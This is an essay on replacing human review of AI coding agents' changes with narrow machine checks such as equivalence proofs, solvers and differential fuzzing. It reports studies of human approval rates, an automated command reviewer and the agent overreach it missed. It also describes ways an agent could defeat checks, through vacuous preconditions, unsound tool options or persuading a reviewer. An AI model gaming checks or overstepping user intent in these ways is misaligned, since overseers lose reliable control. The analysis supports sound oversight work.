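# Narrow machine-checkable invariants as a substitute for human review of AI agents' output

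## Human review of agent work and what a machine check can replace

A machine-checkable invariant is a precisely stated property that must hold of a piece of work, or before and after every action, and that a program can test. Examples are "this edit does not change what the code does" and "this command deletes nothing outside the build folder". Software engineers have used invariants for decades. AI agents, which write code and run commands over many steps with little supervision, now produce changes faster than people can read them. One response is to accept an agent's work without human review once a program has confirmed some narrow property of it. Whether that is wise depends a great deal on what the property doesn't cover.

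Suppose a railway company asks a coding agent to tidy its ticket-sales program. The agent replaces `fare + fare` with `2 * fare` in the function that prices a return trip, and makes three hundred similar edits in the same change. Somebody at the company could read the diff, the list of lines added and removed. Or a program could confirm that the new code gives the same price as the old code for every possible fare.

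A person who reads the diff may notice that return trips should be discounted and that both versions get this wrong. The program can't find that mistake because it only compares the new version with the old. But it applies the same check to the three-hundredth edit as to the first, while human reviewers are less consistent.

### What a check establishes

A check is a mechanical test of whether an output has a stated property, and the checker is the program that runs it. The specification is the formal statement of what the output must satisfy. For the ticket program, it could be that new(*f*) = old(*f*) for every whole number of pence *f*.

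A check is sound if it never accepts an output that lacks the property, and complete if it never rejects one that has it. A check can easily be sound without being complete. For example, a crude checker might remove all comments and spacing from both versions of the ticket program and accept the change only if the remaining words and symbols match exactly. Two versions that match behave the same, so the checker is sound. But it also rejects the harmless change from `fare + fare` to `2 * fare`, so it is not complete.

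Even this checker needs some care. A C program can print its own line numbers, so deleting a comment that takes up a line can change its output. If the specification covers printed output, a checker that ignores line numbers is unsound.

An incomplete check rejects some good changes, so someone has to look at them or the agent has to try again. An unsound check approves some bad changes, which is usually worse. Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that no checker can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish when deciding whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. Designers of such checkers therefore have to give up one of these properties, and for supervising agents it should normally be completeness.

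Acceptance guarantees the property only if everything in the trusted base works correctly. For the ticket program, the trusted base includes the checker, the software that splits the source text into words and symbols, the compiler that turns the source into a runnable program, and the specification, which assumes that fares are whole numbers of pence. A bug in any of these, not just the checker, can make an accepted change unsafe.

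### Why checking can cost less than producing

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes 23 attempts if you try the prime numbers in order, ending at 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A child who would never have found the factors can do it, and the product is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician or from someone trying to mislead.

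The child is in the position of a weak overseer, meaning a person, program or smaller model that could not produce or fully judge the work. The strong agent is the more capable AI system that did the work. A weak overseer ordinarily has to trust the agent about much of the work, but it can verify a particular property itself if there is a sound check for that property that is easy to run.

Formal proofs show the same gap on a much larger scale. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Finding the steps may take years, but the checker only has to confirm that each one fits a rule, and it rejects the proof at the first that does not. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core. As of 2009 it consisted of 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years,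 or about half a person-day per line of code.

Kleppmann expects language models to take over most of the work of writing proofs, and considers this one of the best uses for them. A model that invents a false step does no harm, because the checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again. The checker is a small, verified program, so very little depends on the agent's honesty or competence. Kleppmann concludes that people could stop reading AI-written code, much as they already don't read the machine code a compiler produces. The hard part would then be the specification, because someone still has to work out whether the proved property is the one they cared about.

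Machine checking can still take a lot of computation. A checker that receives two versions of a large program, without a proof that they are equivalent, has to search for the reason itself. Checking tends to take much less computation when the property is shallow or when the agent supplies evidence with its work. Some things reviewers care about, such as whether the code is well designed, have no specification to check against.

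People reviewing code consider who wrote it and how the author explains it. These cues are much less useful when the author is a strong agent, which can explain a bad change as fluently as a good one. A proof checker uses only the code, the specification and the proof, so its verdict does not depend on the identity or motives of whoever supplied them.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

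The case for machine checks also depends on how well people review agents' work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an unusually direct measurement of this. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in manual mode it asks the user for permission before running a command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

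The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so having a tester review those commands as well would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

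Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure shows little by itself, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They seem to pay more attention when judging whether the agent has understood the job than when answering repeated requests to run shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether. Part of the problem is that the prompt shows the text of a command but not the effects that a trial run would reveal.

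The 13.6% figure is probably not a reliable measure of human reviewers' general ability. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers also had no stake in the files they were supposed to protect. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably do better, though the study doesn't show by how much. The lack of a stake is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the testers had no stake at the start either.

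Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

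The automated reviewer in these comparisons relies mostly on a model's judgement rather than a proof. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version, which starts with two fixed rules. It allows tools that cannot modify anything, such as a file search, and edits to files inside the project folder. These rules are narrow invariants in the sense defined above, and a program can test them without understanding the task. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a language model. The model first gives a quick yes or no, tuned to block too much. If it flags the action, the model reasons at more length in a second pass about whether to allow it.

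The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user said "clean up the PR", and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

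Its designers did borrow from proof checkers by removing the agent's own prose before the reviewing model sees the record. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer performed worse on the test set of overstepping agents when the designers left in the prose and the tools' outputs. But the agent can still influence the reviewer through its choice of actions, which the reviewer has to interpret.

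### The load on people who review code

Reviewers spend longer reading pull requests, the bundles of code changes that an author submits for approval before they join the main program, than approving commands. The main problem is volume. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 working paper on more than 100,000 developers, finds that successive AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by a cumulative 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. Some companies are pushing for more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that committed in mid-2025 to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

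*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, in which 45% called review capacity the biggest single bottleneck in delivering software. Two thirds said that pull requests had grown. Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood such code as thoroughly as code written by people. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and could benefit from findings that reviewers are overloaded. The survey also collected opinions about workload and did not measure it directly.

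*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a Harvard working paper, measures the effect of coding agents on software output, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at firms that had adopted them with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet done so. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant rise in finished work and could rule out one larger than 12%.

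The extra code that AI agents wrote was held up in review. The time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026, so the 49% figure is out of date. Woodruff (2026), a software developer, summarises the new version in the commentary *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Across 655 firms, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Part of this is waiting, but active review also takes 58.5% longer. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. A few days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the growing volume of changes by approving them with little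 scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff still notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

So code review at these firms has not become careless in the way that approval of permission prompts has. People are reading more closely and taking longer to do it. But *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers across 103 code repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. The same thing happened in repositories without agents, so the agents are probably not the cause. Even so, an overseer who relies on human review should not assume that its quality stays constant.

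The value of a check also depends on which part of the review it replaces. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. AI is moving reviewers there towards questions of design and intent, and developers found it useful to save their attention for the concerns that mattered most. A proof that three hundred edits change nothing would fit this well, since it would remove the most tedious reading and leave a person free to ask about the missing discount. Simply adding an AI reviewer may not help much, as survey respondents who used one did not report less difficulty in keeping up.

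### A proof, a test and an opinion

People use "automated review" to mean three things, and the ticket program illustrates the differences. The first is a proved property. If a sound checker accepts a proof that new(*f*) = old(*f*) for every whole number *f*, and the trusted base works, then the new code gives the same price as the old code for every fare. This holds however clever the agent is. The proof establishes only that the prices match, so it would still succeed if the old price were wrong.

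Passing tests show only that the code works on the cases somebody tried. If the test suite runs the function only on fares of 0 and 2, an agent could replace `fare + fare` with `fare * fare` and pass, because 0 + 0 = 0 × 0 and 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. At a fare of 10, the passenger would pay 100 instead of 20. More tests would expose this mistake, but tests can also leave whole aspects of a change unchecked. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes of the kind that a popular coding benchmark grades automatically. The maintainers would not have merged many of the changes that passed the automatic grader. Their possible reasons for rejecting a change included poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure at the task itself.

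A reviewing model can catch a wider range of problems than the proof or the tests. It might well notice, for example, that return trips should have a discount. But it also makes mistakes, and an error rate measured on one set of cases may not hold for others. Versions of Anthropic's reviewer missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, 17% of the real cases of overstepping and, after improvements, 7% of a set of synthetic attacks built by the safety company Apollo Research. A stronger agent might get more past the reviewer than these figures suggest. The risk is greater if the same model writes and reviews the code, since the misunderstanding that produced the bad code may also lead the model to approve it. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote.

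## Proving that a code change preserves behaviour

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, and the three hundred edits to the ticket program are a typical case. A checker can prove that such a change is harmless only if somebody has defined "what it does" exactly. The usual definition compares the two versions input by input. They are equivalent if, for every input *x* that satisfies a precondition Φ,

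obs(old(*x*)) = obs(new(*x*)).

The precondition Φ specifies which inputs the program has to handle. The function obs returns the observable part of a run, such as the returned value, the contents of any output files and whether the program crashed. A change is semantics-preserving if, for every input that satisfies Φ, obs gives the same result for the versions before and after it.

Most definitions leave timing, memory use and log messages out of obs, since otherwise almost any edit would count as a change. This omission can be dangerous. Suppose a function compares a customer's access code with the correct one and deliberately checks every character, even after finding a mismatch. A version that stops at the first mismatch gives the same answers, but it takes slightly longer when more of the leading characters are right, so an attacker who can time it precisely could work out the access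 code one character at a time.

Even the returned value can be ambiguous. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) describes a refactoring in an open-source Apache library that replaced three lines of Java with one. The old code returned a new list copied from an internal array, while the new code returns a list that shares the array's storage. Both lists contain the same items, but adding an item to the new one causes an error, and replacing an item in it also changes the library's internal data. The two versions are equivalent if obs covers only the items in the list when the function returns, but not if it also covers what callers can do with the list afterwards.

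### Comparing text, syntax trees and compiled code

The simplest check compares the two texts while ignoring spaces and line breaks. It accepts re-indented code but rejects even a renamed variable. It is also unsound for Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop. If an agent moves the line that sends a receipt four spaces to the left, the check would accept the edit even if that takes the line out of the loop over customers, so that only the last customer gets a receipt.

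Comparing syntax trees avoids this problem. A syntax tree is the nested structure that a parser builds from program text. For `price + 2 * fee`, the tree has an addition at the top, with `price` on one side and a multiplication on the other. The tree normally omits comments and redundant parentheses, but it reflects Python's indentation. Black, a program that reformats Python code, builds the tree before and after reformatting and stops with an error if the two differ. This check accepts breaking a long line into several or changing single quotation marks to double ones. It would reject changing `fare + fare` to `2 * fare`, because an addition and a multiplication give different trees.

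Black allows a few differences between the trees. For instance, it tidies the spacing in docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write at the top of functions. Its developers argue in the documentation that this has no practical consequence, because the programs they know of that use docstrings ignore such spacing. They are probably right, but a Python program can read its own docstrings, so the check is not strictly sound.

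Before March 2024, the check ignored spacing changes in all strings, so it missed errors when Black incorrectly reformatted the contents of certain unusual strings. Black (2024) limited this exception to docstrings, so the formatter now stops when it would make an unsafe change to any other string.

Moving a comment can also change how a program behaves. A Python comment such as `# -*- coding: latin-1 -*-` tells Python how to decode the file, but only if it is on one of the first two lines. Black's *Change Log* records an October 2026 fix that stops the formatter from moving such a comment into that position. A comparison of syntax trees can miss the move because neither tree contains the comment.

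A checker can also compile both versions and compare the resulting machine code. The Linux kernel's *scripts* directory includes a tool for this called objdiff. Its author wrote it while adding two cryptographic drivers to the kernel. That job involved cleanup commits that changed more than 90% of the lines, which would be tedious to search by hand for one accidental change to a cipher.

Identical machine code is strong evidence that a change preserves behaviour. It runs at the same speed and uses the same memory, so this check would catch the change to the access-code function that leaks information through timing. The check accepts renamed local variables, and it may accept `2 * fare`, since a good compiler often produces the same instruction for both expressions. But it rejects any harmless edit that makes the compiler produce different instructions. Early versions of objdiff could also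 reject an edit that only shifted line numbers, because the compiler records those numbers for debugging. Stephen Boyd, a kernel developer, changed the tool to ignore them. Each comparison covers only one type of processor and one configuration, so it misses any change to code that the compiler skips in that configuration.

Developers of the Go programming language use a related check when they tidy up its compiler. Their tool, toolstash, keeps a copy of the old compiler. According to Debian's copy of the tool's source file, *main.go*, toolstash runs the old and new compilers on the same program and requires identical output, apart from a recorded version number. A script in Go's *cmd/toolstash* directory repeats the comparison on the whole standard library for every supported combination of operating system and processor.

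This test is demanding, but it does not prove that the cleanup preserved the compiler's behaviour. The standard library is only a sample of the programs people write, so the comparison would still succeed if the cleanup broke the handling of a construct the library never uses.

### Refactoring tools that check before they edit

An overseer can rely on the tool that made a change instead of comparing the two finished versions. *//go:fix inline and the source-level inliner* (Donovan, 2026) describes such a tool for Go, an inliner, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body. A library's author can mark an outdated function, and the inliner then rewrites every call to it, usually so that the program calls the newer function directly. When Donovan wrote about it, the inliner had prepared more than 18,000 sets of changes to Google's code.

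Simple substitution can change behaviour. Go's notes on an earlier version give the example of a function `twice(x)` that returns `x + x`. Replacing the call `twice(g())` with `g() + g()` would run `g` twice. If `g` sells the next available seat and returns its price, the customer would buy two seats. The inliner substitutes the expression only if it can show that this is safe. Otherwise it saves the result of `g()` in a variable and adds the variable to itself. The automatic version leaves a call alone when it can't remove it cleanly, as with some functions that schedule work for when they finish.

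These precautions are unnecessary if, for example, `g` only reads a number that nothing else changes. In that case, the inliner's version is clumsier than what a person would write. Donovan accepts this in exchange for changes that need only "the most cursory review".

The tool needs about 7,000 lines of dense code to get these details right, and all of that code is part of the trusted base. One known gap is that inlining can affect a program that inspects its own chain of function calls. Donovan says in *cmd/gorename* that an earlier Go renaming tool makes all the necessary checks, apart from a couple of minor gaps and two, involving reflection and interfaces, that no tool could close completely. Reflection lets a running program look up parts of itself by name. If a program looks up "price" this way, renaming `price` to `fare` can break it, and the renaming tool cannot always detect this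 in advance. An interface is a list of methods that a value must have. A running program can test whether a value has those methods, so renaming one of them can change the result. The renaming tool checks only the interface cases that affect whether the program compiles.

Ayub and colleagues cite a study that found more than 20 previously unreported bugs in the refactoring features of Eclipse and NetBeans, two widely used programming environments, by running them on generated Java programs. A refactoring tool should not count as trusted merely because it comes with a popular editor.

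The overseer also has to control the tools' settings, because an agent that chooses its own could turn off the protection the overseer relies on. Go's inliner has an option, labelled "unsound" in its source code, to ignore side effects. *The uncompromising code formatter* describes Black's `--fast` option, which lets confident users skip the syntax-tree check.

### Why a sound checker must refuse some harmless changes

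Donovan remarks that the inliner will never be finished, because of the limit on equivalence checkers that follows from Turing's work. Henry Gordon Rice published a more general theorem in 1953. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it and others don't, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. "Gives the same outputs as the old version" is one such property.

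No checker can decide for every code change whether it preserves behaviour, even when both versions of the code always finish. Let *M* be any program that takes no input. Suppose the old version of a function returns 0 for every whole number *n*, and the new version runs *M* for *n* steps, then returns 1 if *M* has stopped and 0 otherwise. Both versions always finish, and they are equivalent exactly when *M* never stops. A checker that could always tell whether they are equivalent could therefore tell whether *M* ever stops, which Turing showed no program can do for every *M*.

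So a sound checker that always finishes has to reject some harmless changes. It must wrongly reject infinitely many pairs of programs, so no finite list of exceptions can fix the problem. If it wrongly rejected only finitely many, its designers could list them all as exceptions and have the perfect checker that Rice ruled out.

This is less of a problem than it sounds. Most refactorings look nothing like the construction above, and an agent whose harmless change fails the check can try writing it another way. The theorem also assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large. If a fare fits in 32 bits, a computer can try all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values. But trying all 2⁶⁴ pairs of two 32-bit inputs would take about 585 years at a billion pairs per second.

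### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can compare two versions of a function without trying every input one by one. The checker gives the solver a formula stating that some permitted input makes the two versions return different results. If the solver finds such an input, the versions are not equivalent, and the agent receives the input as a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the versions return the same result for every permitted input.

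Suppose the ticket program searches a sorted table of fares by repeatedly looking at the middle row. The old code finds the middle between rows *a* and *b* with *a* + (*b* − *a*)/2, and an agent shortens this to (*a* + *b*)/2. The two are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but a signed 32-bit integer holds values only from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, and in many languages a result above the maximum wraps around to the minimum.

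If *a* = *b* = 2³⁰, the old version gives 2³⁰ + 0/2 = 2³⁰. In the new version, *a* + *b* should be 2³¹, but that is one more than the largest value the integer type can hold, so it wraps around to −2³¹, and half of that is −2³⁰. The program would then look up a negative row number and probably crash.

The solver can find a case like this because the checker represents each number as 32 bits and addition as the rules for carrying from one bit to the next. This lets the solver rule out enormous groups of inputs at once. For instance, if the lowest few bits already force the two results to agree in those positions, the solver doesn't need to try every combination of the other bits separately.

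With the added precondition 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b* ≤ 2³⁰ − 1, the sum *a* + *b* is at most 2³¹ − 2, which fits, so nothing wraps around. Since *b* − *a* is not negative, both divisions round down, and both versions give (*a* + *b*)/2 rounded down. The solver will find no counterexample, and the checker will accept the change.

Each part of the precondition matters. Without *a* ≤ *b*, for example, the inputs could be *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The shorter version then gives 1/2, which rounds to 0. The longer version gives 1 + (−1)/2, which is 1 in languages such as Java and Rust because their integer division rounds towards zero.

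The overseer must therefore approve the precondition too. A table of fares is very unlikely to have a billion rows, so the upper limit is reasonable here. The same limit would be a mistake in code that handles arbitrary sensor readings. The solver can't detect this mistake, since it only considers inputs that the precondition permits. An agent could even propose the precondition that *a* < *b* and *b* < *a*. No input satisfies it, so there is no counterexample and any two programs count as equivalent. If agents may write their own preconditions without approval, the check is worthless. Even if the overseer approves a precondition, something must still ensure that the rest of the program satisfies it.

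Compiler researchers have used this kind of comparison since the 1990s. Proving that a compiler translates every program correctly is very hard, so in 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed checking each translation after the compiler has made it, which they called translation validation. This method suits AI agents well because the checker needs no information about how the new version was produced. It treats the agent as a compiler that might be wrong, or even malicious, and compares the original code with the new version.

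Loops are the main obstacle, because the formula has a fixed length but a loop may run any number of times. Many tools write out the loop a set number of times, say ten. The check then misses a difference that first appears on the eleventh pass, so it is unsound unless the tool also proves that the loop never runs that long. Solvers can also time out, particularly on formulas with a lot of multiplication, and a sound checker has to treat a timeout as a rejection.

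### From an extracted function to a machine-checked proof

A proof can cover any number of passes through a loop. In *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust*, Britton, Pak and Potanin (2026) built REM2.0, a system released in January 2026 that refactors code and then tries to prove automatically that the code's behaviour has not changed. It performs only one refactoring, moving a block of code out of a long function into a new function and putting a call in its place.

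This is harder in Rust than in most languages. Every value has a single owner, and other code may borrow it under strict rules. When a block moves into a new function, the tool has to decide whether to hand over, lend or copy each value. The compiler catches many wrong choices but not all of them. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to each of the first three numbers in the array [0, 0, 5, 9], which should give [1, 1, 6, 9]. The compiler accepts a faulty extraction that gives the new function a copy of the array. That function updates the copy and then discards it, so the original is still [0, 0, 5, 9].

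REM2.0 works as follows:

1. It moves the selected code into a new function. If necessary, it then adjusts the function's declaration until the compiler accepts the program.
2. It puts the old and new versions into two small, separate packages.
3. A program called Charon translates the compiler's internal form of each package into a language that makes all owning and borrowing explicit.
4. A second program, Aeneas, turns the result into pure functions, which have no memory to modify. A function that used to change an array in place now takes an array and returns a new one.
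5. REM2.0 writes out the proof obligation, the exact statement that must be proved. It then passes this and a short automatic proof to Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

The proof obligation is

for every *x* in Dom(*f*), ⟦*f*⟧(*x*) = ⟦*f*′⟧(*x*),

where *f* is the old function, *f*′ is the new one, Dom(*f*) is the set of inputs *f* can take and the double brackets stand for the translation by Aeneas. This is a simple case of the general definition of equivalence. There is no separate precondition because Rust's own rules already restrict the inputs. There is no obs either, since a pure function does nothing observable except return a result. In the array example, the old function's translation returns the updated array and the faulty version's returns the original one. The proof fails, and the programmer gets an option to undo the change.

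Britton and colleagues tried the system on 20 benchmarks and proved 19 of them. The first ten are very small functions, and each proof took between 1.7 and 2.2 seconds from start to finish. The other ten are meant to resemble real software, and the nine successful proofs took between 3.9 and 4.4 seconds. These times assume that Charon's translation is already cached. Translating the larger cases takes 9 to 15 seconds, so the first check would take about 12 to 18 seconds, which is slow for somebody waiting at an editor but hardly matters for an agent working unattended.

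The failed proof involved a harmless change. The function adds up the delays between attempts at a task, and its loop stops when the number of attempts reaches a limit. A person can easily see that the loop ends, but Coq accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the recursion ends, and the translation obscured this. Rice's theorem implies that some failures of this general kind are unavoidable, but a better translation would probably fix this one.

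Britton and colleagues also introduced a small behavioural mistake into each of the 19 proved cases, while making sure that the code still compiled. The system rejected all 19. The main reason to trust an accepted proof, however, is that no proof can exist for a pair of functions that behave differently, provided that Charon, Aeneas and Coq are correct and REM2.0 has stated the right obligation.

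The 19 out of 20 says little about how often the method would work on ordinary Rust code, because the researchers chose benchmarks that the translation could handle. The excluded features are common:

- code marked `unsafe`, which bypasses some of Rust's rules
- closures, which are small functions that a program can store and pass around
- loops inside other loops
- values that a program can modify through a shared reference
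- anything that runs concurrently

Some of the standard shortcuts for comparing values also had to be removed. None of the functions is longer than 44 lines. The paper describes the larger ten in one place as functions from existing projects and in another as new code written to imitate business software.

When code uses a feature that REM2.0 can't translate, the tool rightly reports this separately from a failed proof and never counts the change as verified. But in an organisation with a lot of concurrent code, most changes would still need some other kind of review. Even a verified change may alter speed or logging, as Britton and colleagues acknowledge.

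The proofs are also simple. In the paper's printed examples, Coq replaces each function name with its definition and confirms that the two sides are the same. This works well for extracted functions, since replacing the call with its definition roughly restores the original code. It would not work for `fare + fare` and `2 * fare`, which are equal because of a fact about arithmetic. Someone, possibly the agent, would have to supply a longer proof.

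### Requesting a refactoring instead of submitting a diff

REM2.0 has an easier task than a checker of arbitrary changes because it performed the refactoring it is checking, so the type of change is already known. An overseer can gain the same advantage by restricting what the agent submits. If an agent submits three hundred edits as a diff, any of them could contain anything, and the checker has to establish why each one is harmless. The agent could instead submit a request such as "rename `fare` to `base_fare` in the pricing module". The overseer would then run a trusted refactoring tool on its own copy of the original code, without the agent ever editing the text. The overseer would only have to confirm that the request is on a list of approved refactorings and that the tool is running with approved settings, which a very simple program can do.

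pkg.go.dev's *git-generate* (2025) documents a looser version of this idea for human programmers. The author of a change puts a script in the message that accompanies it, and the command reruns the script on the earlier code to regenerate the change. A reviewer can then read a few lines of script instead of a diff that may run to thousands. But a short script isn't necessarily a safe one. The documentation's own example replaces the word "Old" with "New" in every file in a folder. In the ticket program, that could turn a message about "Old Town station" into one about "New Town station". A script can also run any command at all, so an overseer shouldn't run an agent's script outside a sandbox. A request for a named refactoring has neither problem if the tool is sound.

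The tool preserves the behaviour of whatever code it starts from, including bad code. Suppose an agent makes a harmful edit to the body of a library function and then uses the inliner to copy that body into a thousand places. The inlining preserves the edited function's behaviour, so the overseer has to review the first edit as a change in behaviour.

Many useful edits aren't built into any tool, so the overseer still needs a solver, a proof or a person to check them. Real changes also tend to mix refactoring with other work. Ayub and colleagues cite a study in which about 74% of commits involved some refactoring, and an equivalence checker will rightly reject a commit that also fixes a bug. Submitting the two parts separately avoids this. In November 2024, for example, the Go developer Russ Cox split a refactoring from the security feature it was preparing for, so that the refactoring could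 go through the toolstash comparison on its own. If the railway required the same of its agent, a checker could handle the three hundred tidying edits, and a person would only have to read the few lines that introduce the return discount.

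## Testing for changed behaviour when proof is out of reach

Much everyday code contains closures, nested loops or calls to other systems, which the solvers and proof tools can't handle. An overseer can still use differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on many generated inputs and checks whether they behave differently. Any difference proves that the change altered behaviour. But the method is unsound as a check that a change is semantics-preserving, because the versions may differ on inputs it didn't try. An overseer who relies on it needs to know how much it is likely to miss.

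### Running both versions on generated inputs

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Work out which inputs the program has to handle.
2. Generate many such inputs.
3. Run both versions on each input and compare the outputs.
4. Reject the change at the first mismatch, and give the agent that input as a counterexample.

The first step used to take a lot of manual work. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model for it. The fuzzer, which produces the test inputs, works with raw bytes, and random bytes rarely form a valid input. The model therefore writes a generator, a short program that converts any string of bytes into a valid input. For a function that searches a sorted list, the generator produces a sorted list of distinct whole numbers and a number to look for, which is only sometimes in the list.

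DIFUZZI tries the generator on 100 random byte strings and checks that the old program finishes normally on each result. If anything fails, the model gets the error messages and can try again, up to three attempts in all. The fuzzer then records which code each input runs in both versions, and uses this to steer later inputs towards code it has not reached. By default it stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds.

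Dristi and Dwyer tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of programs. It caught every behaviour-changing edit in the pairs that differed by one small deliberate mutation. Among pairs where a person or a model had written the second program separately, it caught 92% of those that behaved differently, compared with 82% for the best of three language models asked to judge the code. The researchers used the benchmarks' own test suites to decide which pairs differed, so DIFUZZI may have missed some differences that those suites also missed. It also compares only returned values and printed output, so it would not detect that the new version had deleted a file.

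The generator has a similar role to the precondition in a proof, and the overseer has to approve it for the same reason. Suppose the old code always finds the first of several equal fares and the new code may find any of them. If the generator only makes lists of distinct fares, the fuzzer won't detect this difference, however long it runs.

### How often models change behaviour while refactoring

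In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used an earlier version of this method to measure how often models break code. They asked six models to refactor 364 Python exercises from three datasets twice, once to make the code faster and once to make it simpler, which gave 4,368 refactorings. They told the models to return the original code if they could not change it safely. They discarded the versions that failed to compile or ran out of time, and fuzzed the remaining 3,538 with 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each whole program.

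The fuzzer found changed behaviour in 933 of the refactorings, or 26%. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, and simplifying code broke it about as often as speeding it up. Just over a fifth of the faulty refactorings (202) passed all the tests that came with the datasets. More tests did not help much. One dataset has about 21 tests per exercise and another has three, yet both suites missed about 22% of the faulty refactorings.

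Those six models, which also include CodeLlama, are far behind today's. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on six newer models, released between June and September 2026. The agents had to make existing code run faster without changing anything its callers could observe. Each agent attempted 60 tasks three times, and hidden tests compared the returned values, errors, printed output and exit codes of the old and new versions.

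Of the 1,080 submissions, 774 (72%) passed every comparison. The rate was 57% for Claude Sonnet 5, 79% for GPT-6 Astra and 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Agents preserved the code's behaviour 86.5% of the time when they kept it in its original language, but 32.6% of the time when they rewrote a whole package in another language. The results show that current agents often break code they have been told to preserve. They do not show whether newer models have improved on GPT-4o at short exercises, because these tasks involve up to 48,000 lines of code. Some of the errors are very small. One rewritten library for network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 assertions and failed on a few obscure rules.

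### What agreement on 2,000 inputs is worth

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the inputs a generator produces would expose a difference. A random input misses the difference with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a change gives the wrong answer on one input in a thousand (*q* = 0.001), the chance that a test with 2,000 random inputs (*n* = 2,000) misses it is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. With 1,000 inputs, the chance is about 37%.

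The same formula shows what an overseer can conclude after *n* inputs without a mismatch. By the usual 95% standard, a value of *q* is implausible if it would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is where (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small, gives

*q* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 2,000 agreements, the overseer can be 95% confident that *q* is below 0.15%. If the railway sells a million tickets a day, and real fares resemble the generated ones, that still allows up to 1,500 wrong prices a day. Lowering the limit to one ticket in a million would take three million runs, which is easy for a pricing function but not for a program that needs a minute per run.

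These figures are only a rough guide for a fuzzer like DIFUZZI's, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones rather than drawing them independently. *STADS* (2018) proposes a method better suited to fuzzers, borrowed from ecologists who estimate how many species a survey has missed. It uses what the fuzzer has found so far to estimate the probability that the next input will reveal something new.

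### Differences outside the sample

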